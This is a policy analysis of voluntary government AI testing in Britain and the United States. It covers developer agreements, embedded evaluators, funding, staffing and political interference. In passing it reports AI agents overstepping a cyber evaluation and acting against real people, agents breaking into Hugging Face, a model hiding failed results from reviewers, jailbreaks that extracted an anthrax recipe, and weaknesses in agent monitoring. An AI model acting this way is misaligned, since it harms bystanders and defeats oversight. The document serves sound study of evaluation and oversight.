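Realistic tests can put people outside the test at risk. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and the agents misused it in a few runs. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened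 controls on internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designed the tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October.

For several weeks, then, the British government could not run its most demanding tests of the ability that worried it most. The tighter controls are clearly justified, but they make it harder to find out what a model can do. An agent with restricted internet access lacks some of an attacker's tools, so it may fail at something it could do outside the laboratory. The restrictions may also reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

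## Do companies cooperate when they are free to refuse?

When testing is voluntary, even the best test is useless if the developer doesn't hand over the model in time. The leading American developers usually hand their models over, but they have been less willing to delay a launch until the testers finish or to let testers publish all the evidence they saw.

### From promises to agreements

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. The following month seven American companies, including Amazon and Meta, promised the White House that they would test models for security risks before release, partly through outside experts. Developers at the Bletchley Park summit that November accepted that governments should have a role in testing. None of these promises specified which version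 of a model a government would receive or how long before launch, and no law backed them.

Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had not let the British institute test their forthcoming models. Some developers also did not want to repeat the tests in every country. The dispute eased within months, when Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's June launch. OpenAI did the same with o1 later that year.

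The American institute announced written agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The companies agreed to give it access to "major new models" before and after release, in wording quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Under the Trump administration, CAISI renegotiated both agreements to match its new instructions.

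On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI would struggle to run so many evaluations without regular help from developers. But the total appears to combine tests before and after release, and NIST did not report how many new models the companies had launched without showing them to CAISI.

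Later that month the Commerce Department removed the web section describing the three new agreements and gave no reason, as Transformer reported. CAISI kept testing models, according to two people familiar with its work.

### What an agreement grants

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, while they train it, and they may adjust its safeguards until launch day, so it matters which version outside assessors test. For o3, released in 2025, OpenAI gave them early checkpoints and then the final launch candidates, according to its survey response in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Assessors have more time with an early checkpoint, but it may behave differently from the finished product, while a launch candidate is closer to what customers will use but leaves little time for testing.

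NIST's announcement does not set a minimum testing period. The experience of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has worked with OpenAI for years, shows the risk of a rushed test. METR complained that it had relatively little time with o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It thought the models would have scored higher with more work to bring out their best performance. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

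CAISI gets more generous terms on safeguards. Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, a substantial concession because a criminal would find these versions far more useful than the ones on sale. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities and participation by evaluators from other parts of government.

To test the safeguards themselves, however, evaluators need the finished version, and the announcement does not promise that they will get it before launch.

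The terms on publication are also weak. The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency. NIST's account of the 2026 agreements mentions information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", but no right for CAISI to publish its findings.

### Who has not signed

The five companies with announced CAISI agreements are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta and Amazon are the most prominent American companies without one, although both made the White House promise of 2023. No Chinese developer has one either, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba.

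A company with no announced CAISI agreement may have refused, may never have been asked, or may have an agreement that is not public. A Chinese company would be unlikely to partner with an agency that checks adversaries' models for hidden vulnerabilities, so CAISI tests Chinese open-weight models after their release.

Meta has been more open with a private evaluator. In early 2026 it joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in an exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR its most capable internal models, along with their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. In return, each company could decide which of its private information METR disclosed.

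### What happens when testers find a flaw

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 is the most instructive case, because the company and the British institute (AISI) report different facts about it. AISI found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI says it dealt with the problem, and that red-teaming campaigns it arranged with outsiders confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But AISI could not properly test the launch version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

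Both accounts can be true. AISI's finding apparently led OpenAI to change its safeguards, which is what supporters of voluntary testing hope for, but nobody independent of OpenAI then confirmed that the change worked. The original attack took six hours to find, so a useful second test might have needed only a few days. However, a developer rushing to fix a flaw may not have a final version ready until the day before launch.

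Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, but acknowledged that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring users and banning suspicious accounts. OpenAI also reserved the most dangerous cyber help for customers it had vetted. The case therefore shows only that OpenAI could release GPT-5.5 before the institute had checked the repair, not that the model was unsafe.

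CAISI has had a clearer success with OpenAI. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the center had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for its user. An attacker could have combined them with other techniques to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI says it fixed both flaws within one business day. Cooperation is easy in a case like this because the repair is quick and the victims would have been the company's own customers.

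According to Transformer, more recent reports from OpenAI on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Developers have little reason to invent flaws in their own products, so this is good evidence that AISI's tests find real problems. It is weaker evidence that CAISI's tests do not, because CAISI may report some findings in classified settings.

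It is harder to find a case where a company delayed or restricted a model because of an institute's voluntary test. The best-known restrictions of 2026 are not examples of this. Anthropic itself decided to hold back Mythos in the spring, and according to Transformer, CAISI was only marginally involved when the government later restricted Anthropic's newest models and GPT-5.6.

Public evidence shows that voluntary testing has a good record of getting particular flaws fixed, but there is almost no public evidence that it has stopped a launch. An institute may have privately persuaded a company to wait without either of them announcing it.

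### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, adds in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks also depend on a company's own procedures and monitoring, which outsiders can't learn about by questioning a model. Apollo wanted evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

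Anthropic has come closest to providing this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, it announced it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. It gave up the right to veto METR's reports but can still remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models.

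Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. The company's announcement two months later was narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Transluce warns in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

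| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's models, safety practices and handling of risk | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good |
| What evaluators can see | About as much as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, and many records of past runs |
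| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages it | Freely with pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know about substantive talks with others | Not among the published terms |
| Limits on publishing | No veto; redactions in set categories, by Anthropic's account | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

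METR also has a pilot at OpenAI, where it can choose what to investigate within the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

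Restrictions on conversations could matter as much as restrictions on data. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that some information was missing, but not that it concerned the monitoring system.

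Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees, she said, are often the people who tell an outsider what to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, but the details are not final.

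Transluce has obtained two protections in the meantime. It will publish which requests for further access OpenAI turned down, and it will give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The restriction on internal-only models is still serious, because the Hugging Face incident involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Outsiders have already found faults this way. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. A METR employee had run a similar test at Anthropic in March 2026, with similar results.

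### More access, more redactions

METR's reports on Anthropic show how publication can become harder as access improves. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or remove any part of it. They saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

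METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published on 5 November and drew on much more private data. It discloses that this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR could tell readers about the redactions and share its main conclusions.

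METR also writes that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the assessment, a much broader right than redacting the set categories Anthropic described in October. The assessment may have come under separate terms, but either way, the October announcement is not a reliable guide to what METR could publish three weeks later.

METR's conclusions were not especially flattering to Anthropic. METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI in research caused most of the acceleration. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning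 threshold. Anthropic let METR publish these findings, which suggests it wanted more than praise. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

On 27 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report on AI research and development at the company. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter of 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity, though she accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day, accepting that some material should not be published but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

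Anthropic's first reason applies only weakly to the second request, because a committee that keeps the report private would not be giving it to Anthropic's competitors, although every additional reader makes a leak a little more likely. The exchange also shows a limit of relying on private evaluation instead of an institute. METR may now see more of Anthropic's daily work than CAISI could under its published terms, but METR's agreement does not entitle a minister or a parliamentary committee to the evidence.

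### Goodwill, profit and fear

Anthropic has given METR much wider access than OpenAI has given any of its four evaluators. The law cannot explain that difference, because both companies face broadly the same federal rules. It probably reflects both what the companies' leaders believe about the risks and the reputation each company wants. Altman's pledge followed Anthropic's and came after the Hugging Face break-in had damaged trust in OpenAI, so competition over reputation may explain some of the cooperation that is credited to goodwill.

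Commercial benefit is a good explanation for why companies accept routine testing. An institute gives a developer access to people skilled at attacking models and, in CAISI's case, experts with security clearances, and it helps the developer fix embarrassing faults before customers find them. The same motive explains where companies stop cooperating. Anthropic's redactions protected its lead over competitors, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without waiting for AISI to retest it.

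The evidence that companies cooperate out of fear is more circumstantial. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted that CAISI announced its three new agreements one day after reports that the administration was considering closer oversight and pre-clearance of new models. The companies could hardly have negotiated the agreements in a day, but they may have known what officials were discussing. The evaluators' pilots also had some official encouragement. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its pilots as fulfilling the accord.

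The interruption of AISI's access in September 2026 is the best evidence that companies consider who has power over them. They had worked with AISI for years and benefited from its tests, but the White House asked them to wait, and it had shown in June that it could take a product off the market. The delay was short and did the developers little harm, so it does not prove that they acted from fear alone, but it suggests that gratitude to a useful tester has little influence on companies when a more powerful government objects.

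Profit is probably the most reliable of these motives as long as testing is cheap and developers control the timetable. It would discourage cooperation if an institute wanted six more weeks with a model and a competitor was about to launch. No developer is publicly known to have delayed a launch in that situation. In the closest comparison, GPT-5.5, OpenAI went ahead with the release.

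## Can a government recruit, fund and protect the experts?

Developers value AISI and CAISI partly because their testers are good at breaking models, and people with that skill can earn far more at a developer. Britain has recruited a sizeable team anyway. The American team is smaller and has less protection. Between April and October 2026, officials above it removed its director, told it to stop publishing model assessments and planned to move three of its senior staff to the White House.

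### What each government pays

British ministers gave AISI's forerunner, the Foundation Model Taskforce, an initial £100 million in April 2023. AISI's current allocation is £240 million for the four financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or an average of £60 million a year, according to the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. The government promised a further £120 million, without giving a period, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October. Spread over the same four years, this would raise the average to £90 million a year.

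The US Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. In 2026 CAISI also has half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, for a total of about $15 million, Transformer reported. The loan explains most of the difference between two published comparisons. An Associated Press story on ABC News put CAISI's allocation at about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, which is consistent with comparing $10 million to £60 million (roughly $80 million). Transformer included the loan and reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. The Star compared £360 million for AISI with $10 million for CAISI, but the British figure must cover several years, while the American figure covers one.

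When Canada's institute opened in November 2024, the government gave it C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. The United States funds its testers at roughly the same level, even though it is home to most of the leading developers.

Some members of Congress tried to secure more money for CAISI. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million for it, more than AISI's yearly average before the October increase. In June 2026, supporters hoped to add a similar sum to the smaller bill then before the House science committee. According to Transformer, they were stopped by a procedural rule that bars a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI. Even after authorising a sum, Congress would have to provide the money in a separate appropriation.

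Running tests takes up little of these budgets. One full run of The Last Ones cost $85 on older closed models, and at that price $10 million would pay for more than 100,000 runs. The money matters much more for hiring people who can design new tests and for research that involves training models.

### Staff and pay

Published counts of AISI's staff differ. The Star reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026, but that figure probably covers only technical staff, since AISI lists more than 100 of them besides its policy, operations and strategy teams. *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement that it had hired AISI's strategy principal, describes the institute as growing "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years. The best guides to pay and nationality rules are AISI's *Careers* page and its American equivalent.

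| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | Roughly 100 (The Star, May 2026) or "hundreds" (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026) | Less than a third of AISI's number (Transformer, mid-2026) |
| Technical staff | More than 100 (AI Security Institute, between September 2025 and September 2026) | No published number; five of six teams do testing or measurement (CAISSI, September 2026) |
| Pay | Up to £145,000 a year below senior leadership (The Star, May 2026) | No range on its careers page (CAISSI, September 2026) |
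| Who may apply | Almost any nationality for technical jobs, with visa sponsorship (AI Security Institute, 2026) | US citizens only (CAISSI, September 2026) |
| Senior departures | Chief technology officer stepped back to a smaller role (Cabinet Office, September 2026); a chief scientist and a research director no longer hold those posts (AI Security Institute, 2026) | Two directors in four months (ABC News, November 2026) |
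| Computing | "Ample", with no figure (AI Security Institute, 2026) | No published figure |

Transformer's ratio implies that CAISI has fewer than 70 people if AISI has about 200 in all, and fewer than 35 if AISI has only 100. Neither body publishes its turnover rate, so the departures of well-known leaders are the only public guide to it. AISI's leadership has not been entirely settled either, since an interim director ran it from September 2025 until at least May 2026.

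Britain gets around civil service pay scales with a "technical talent allowance", which AISI adds to a researcher's base salary. The allowance is ordinary pay, but AISI calculates its 28.97 per cent pension contribution on the base salary alone. For a researcher earning £145,000, of which £70,000 is base salary, AISI would contribute about £20,000 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the contribution were based on the whole salary.

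Even with the allowance, AISI cannot match developers' pay. The Star reported that many AISI staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a "tour of duty" in government. AISI offers them early access to unreleased models, freedom from product deadlines and a chance to influence policy. This has worked well for recruitment, but people on a tour of duty expect to leave, so AISI has to keep replacing them.

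The Associated Press reported that CAISI has lost people too. At the end of September 2026, none of its six teams was hiring, although one still accepted visiting researchers through a fellowship scheme.

### Hiring from the companies under test

AISI's founders recruited heavily from the laboratories whose models it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, its chief scientist and research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. CAISI has also recruited from these laboratories, on a smaller scale. Its head of AI safety in mid-2026 was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models.

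Such experts know where safeguards tend to fail. The Star's article, which first appeared in The New York Times, describes four AISI specialists trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot that kept refusing. They then used their own algorithm to send the model thousands of prompts until it gave a full recipe. An official who could only type requests by hand might have concluded that the safeguards worked.

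Nationality and residence rules limit both bodies. AISI can hire an American researcher straight from San Francisco, but the security clearance needed for secret work usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher who built a cyber test might therefore be unable to attend the meeting where officials compare its results with intelligence about a hostile state. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* notes that the clearance rules can keep experts from sharing what they know in classified meetings, and also lists rigid promotion structures as a source of frustration. CAISI avoids some of this difficulty by hiring only citizens, but it cannot hire the many foreign researchers who work in American AI.

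American hiring law adds further obstacles. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) examines how federal agencies can bring in outside experts. One route lets agencies share the cost of borrowing staff from other institutions but excludes profit-making companies, where much of the expertise is. Another lets agencies hire private-sector consultants, but not for work that regular employees already do. An engineer from a developer could therefore advise CAISI on a new kind of test, but might not be allowed to help staff run the usual ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends special hiring powers, competitive pay and sustained funding for a stronger version of CAISI.

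Former laboratory staff may have conflicts of interest. A tester who kept shares in a former employer would lose money if a bad test result delayed a launch. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs AISI, dealt with this by selling his stake in Anthropic after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026, so the sale cost him a great deal. A tester who kept such shares could be strongly tempted to favour the company.

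Testers who sell their shares may still hope to join a developer in two years, which gives them a reason not to embarrass it now. The government could make testers wait before joining a company whose models they have examined, but that would make a job that already pays much less than industry harder to fill. Barring new recruits from testing their former employer's models for a year or two would hurt recruitment less.

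### The charge of capture

Besides individual careers, critics who think industry has captured the institutes can point to AISI's need for developers' permission to test unreleased models. AISI also shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. According to The Star, the institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at which Sunak heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind about how quickly AI was advancing. In June 2026 OpenAI publicly called for CAISI to be strengthened, which a critic could read as a company preferring a friendly tester to a regulator.

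The best evidence that companies have not captured AISI is that it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which a captured institute would be unlikely to do. This is less reassuring about the findings AISI keeps private, because outsiders cannot tell whether it withheld them to prevent harm or to spare a company embarrassment.

Refusing to hire from industry would not remove the risk of bias, because an institute without anyone who had built a frontier model would have to rely more on developers to explain its test results. Outsiders could check for bias by, for example, repeating a sample of AISI's tests, but they would find it harder to make up for missing skill.

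A small institute may also come to depend on contractors. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions built under a research agreement with CAISI by Scale AI, which makes tests for both private companies and governments. The questions cover knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to carry out a synthesis that could make either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

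The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale says it kept the questions private. CAISI gained a useful test that its own small team might have taken much longer to write. Scale's policy head told FedScoop that the company could "easily" build such tests in any field the government cared about. But if a contractor writes most of the government's tests while also working for developers, officials need enough expertise to notice a weak question or a leak.

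Gifts from developers create a similar risk. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. They make sense for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, but the same gift to AISI would be much harder to defend because AISI judges the donors' products.

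Companies can also influence a testing body through the politicians above it. The Brennan Center noted in June 2026 that some developers had made large donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying his administration for exemptions from regulation. It also thought David Sacks and other influential people around the president could intervene if they found regulators too demanding. Strict conflict-of-interest rules on testers' shares and jobs would not prevent this.

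### CAISI's leaders and reports in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director. The White House had him removed four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

A director who comes from a company the agency tests has a potential conflict of interest, but the agency can usually manage it by having the director sell any shares and stay out of decisions about that company. CAISI kept Christiano in a senior post even though he had worked at OpenAI. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, and that explanation fits better than a general concern about conflicts.

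Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, took charge a week after the Post's report. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The invitation became public only in October, in a report by The Information that Reuters summarised.

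In May the Commerce Department deleted the web section on CAISI's newest testing agreements. In June, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, links the instruction to fears that models such as Mythos could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models internally. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

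Fear of misuse justifies leaving some details out of a report, but it is a poor reason to publish nothing. AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

The halt did not cover everything. After the instruction, CAISI finished and published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 (finished on 8 July) and later Kimi K3. The administration may have been more willing to publish the weaknesses of foreign models than those of American ones, although it has not announced such a policy.

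On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to ask Kratsios and Cairncross to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role in testing and wanted it to work with CAISI. His case for publication was mainly about competition. He argued that CAISI's reports helped American researchers and developers and had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

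Fall's resignation after three months in the job became public on 20 July. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. It had not named one by early November.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported on 12 October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by 8 November CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Formally, CAISI still reports to the director of NIST.

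Critics told the Associated Press that the new arrangement could lead officials to alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring CAISI more influence and money. Britain's experience gives that view some support, because Leung advised the prime minister while she was AISI's chief technology officer, and AISI kept publishing and growing. But British ministers did not tell AISI to stop publishing. The danger in the American arrangement is that Cairncross, who helped order the halt to publication, now has more control over the people who write the reports.

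### What would protect a testing body

Writing an institute into law would make it harder to abolish. Transformer adds that a more stable CAISI might attract more talent. But a statute that only named CAISI and listed its duties would not have saved Burns's job or kept the reports coming, because ministers and presidents can usually replace an official or delay a publication without closing the body.

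AISI has even less formal protection. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate, a unit of its department with no separate legal existence. When the government announced in July 2026 that it would break up that department, AISI's future depended on ministers' decisions. Lord Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he equated to three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported. The extra £120 million in October suggests that ministers still support AISI, but another government could just as easily withdraw that support.

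A fixed term would deal more directly with what happened to Burns. The law could set a term of five years, say, and allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect of duty. American courts might not accept this for every post. In *Seila Law* (2020), the US Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the head of the federal consumer finance regulator, who held a great deal of executive power. The director of an institute that only tests and advises holds much less, so that post might be easier to protect. A fixed term would also make it harder to remove a director who was bad at the job.

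Multi-year funding gives an institute some security, because it can offer researchers contracts without waiting for the next budget. AISI's allocation runs to 2030, although it came as part of its department's budget and a future government could reduce it. CAISI depends on yearly appropriations and a temporary loan. The Brennan Center points out that Congress could create and fund an independent testing authority. Fees from developers would free such a body from some political pressure, but if it set its own fees or competed for customers, it might become too dependent on the industry.

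A duty to publish is the most direct answer to the June instruction. The law could require a public summary of every evaluation within, say, 60 days of a model's release, without dangerous technical details. AISI's published reports show that testers can do this. But someone has to decide which details are too dangerous to publish. If the White House decides, it could withhold almost anything, much as it withheld all 30 records about its testing framework. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring CAISI to send the full version to a committee or an independent inspector, who could object to unjustified cuts.

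An institute that is independent of ministers also needs some accountability to the legislature. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and work. It complained in a letter that AISI had not confirmed a meeting for almost two months, then offered a date when members were away for the party conferences. A statute could require AISI's director to give evidence when a committee asks, which would also let the director report interference publicly.

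Unlike the other protections, the duty to publish gives developers a reason to withhold their next model while testing is voluntary. OpenAI or Anthropic might have refused to sign an agreement with CAISI in 2024 if it had required public reporting. A legislature that wants prompt public findings would therefore do better to pass the duty together with a legal right of access to models.

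## Does expert advice change what governments decide?

AISI and CAISI cannot give orders, so their influence depends partly on how their advice reaches decision-makers and whether those decision-makers have to respond to it.

### How advice reaches a decision

British ministers can ask AISI a question at any time, and no statute requires them to publish the answer or respond to it. For most of 2026, they had an even more direct route through Jade Leung, who held a role at AISI while also serving as the Prime Minister's adviser. Private advice can be quick and frank, but outsiders rarely learn what it was, so they cannot tell whether the government followed it.

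Parliamentary committees choose their own subjects and publish their reports, and by convention the government replies within two months. They can also question people who do not work for ministers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels for a hearing on 13 October. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, appeared on the first as co-founder of Resolution, alongside former employees of AI companies. On the second, the committee put the former employees' warnings to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, appeared on the last with two senior civil servants. Officials give evidence on behalf of their ministers, so Irving was probably freer than de Zoete to criticise the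 government.

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires outside advisory panels to have a charter, a balanced membership and open meetings. When a committee that advises the president submits a public report, the president has a year to tell Congress what action he proposes or why he will take none, but the law does not require him to accept the advice.

A reply may also contain very little. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked for an answer within two weeks and warned that she intended to publish both her letter and his reply. Twelve days later Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote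 to Narayan about AI regulation. Narayan answered within a week with a short letter that ruled nothing out, and enclosed an article he had written for *The Times*.

Ministers can ignore unsolicited advice from learned societies and campaigners. In a 2026 letter, the Royal Statistical Society (RSS) urged Narayan to make sure regulators could demand evidence that high-risk AI systems are accurate, unbiased and reliable in practice. No government decision has been publicly attributed to the letter.

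### The AISI directors' letter

On 29 November 2026, de Zoete and his fellow director Nate Burnikell sent a four-page letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. Burnham read two passages aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons select committees. According to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the directors told him that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They did not know how far it would go, but said one possibility was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

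The directors concluded, while describing themselves as "highly uncertain", that if development continues as it is going, people's means of supervising AI systems and keeping them in check might fall behind what those systems can do.

The argument behind this is that as AI systems do more of the research, progress may speed up, leaving less time to find problems, and people may lose sight of how the work is done. The directors wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*,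 2026).

Faisal also reports some of the evidence available to AISI. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. These company figures measure how much work AI does, not whether it could do all of it. AISI's own evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra bears more directly on oversight. The model hid failed results from reviewers and missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of the transcripts it reviewed. A company that relied on such a model to check other AI systems would miss some of their misbehaviour.

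The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, explains why the directors were so uncertain. AI agents already write code, run experiments and, in some projects, test their own ideas, but people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. AISI sees reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

Some of this caution disappeared as the warning spread. Burnham read the directors' caveats to the committee, then added in his own words that recursive self-improvement seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Reuters story in The Straits Times attributed that phrase to the letter. In the official announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham described the world as "approaching a dangerous tipping point". The directors may agree with him, but their published conclusion was about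 what could happen. Someone who read only the news coverage would think AISI was more certain than it was.

### What the letter caused

Burnham used the hearing to announce a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon. Most of what he announced originated before the letter.

| Measure | Earlier origin | Likely effect of the letter |
|---|---|---|
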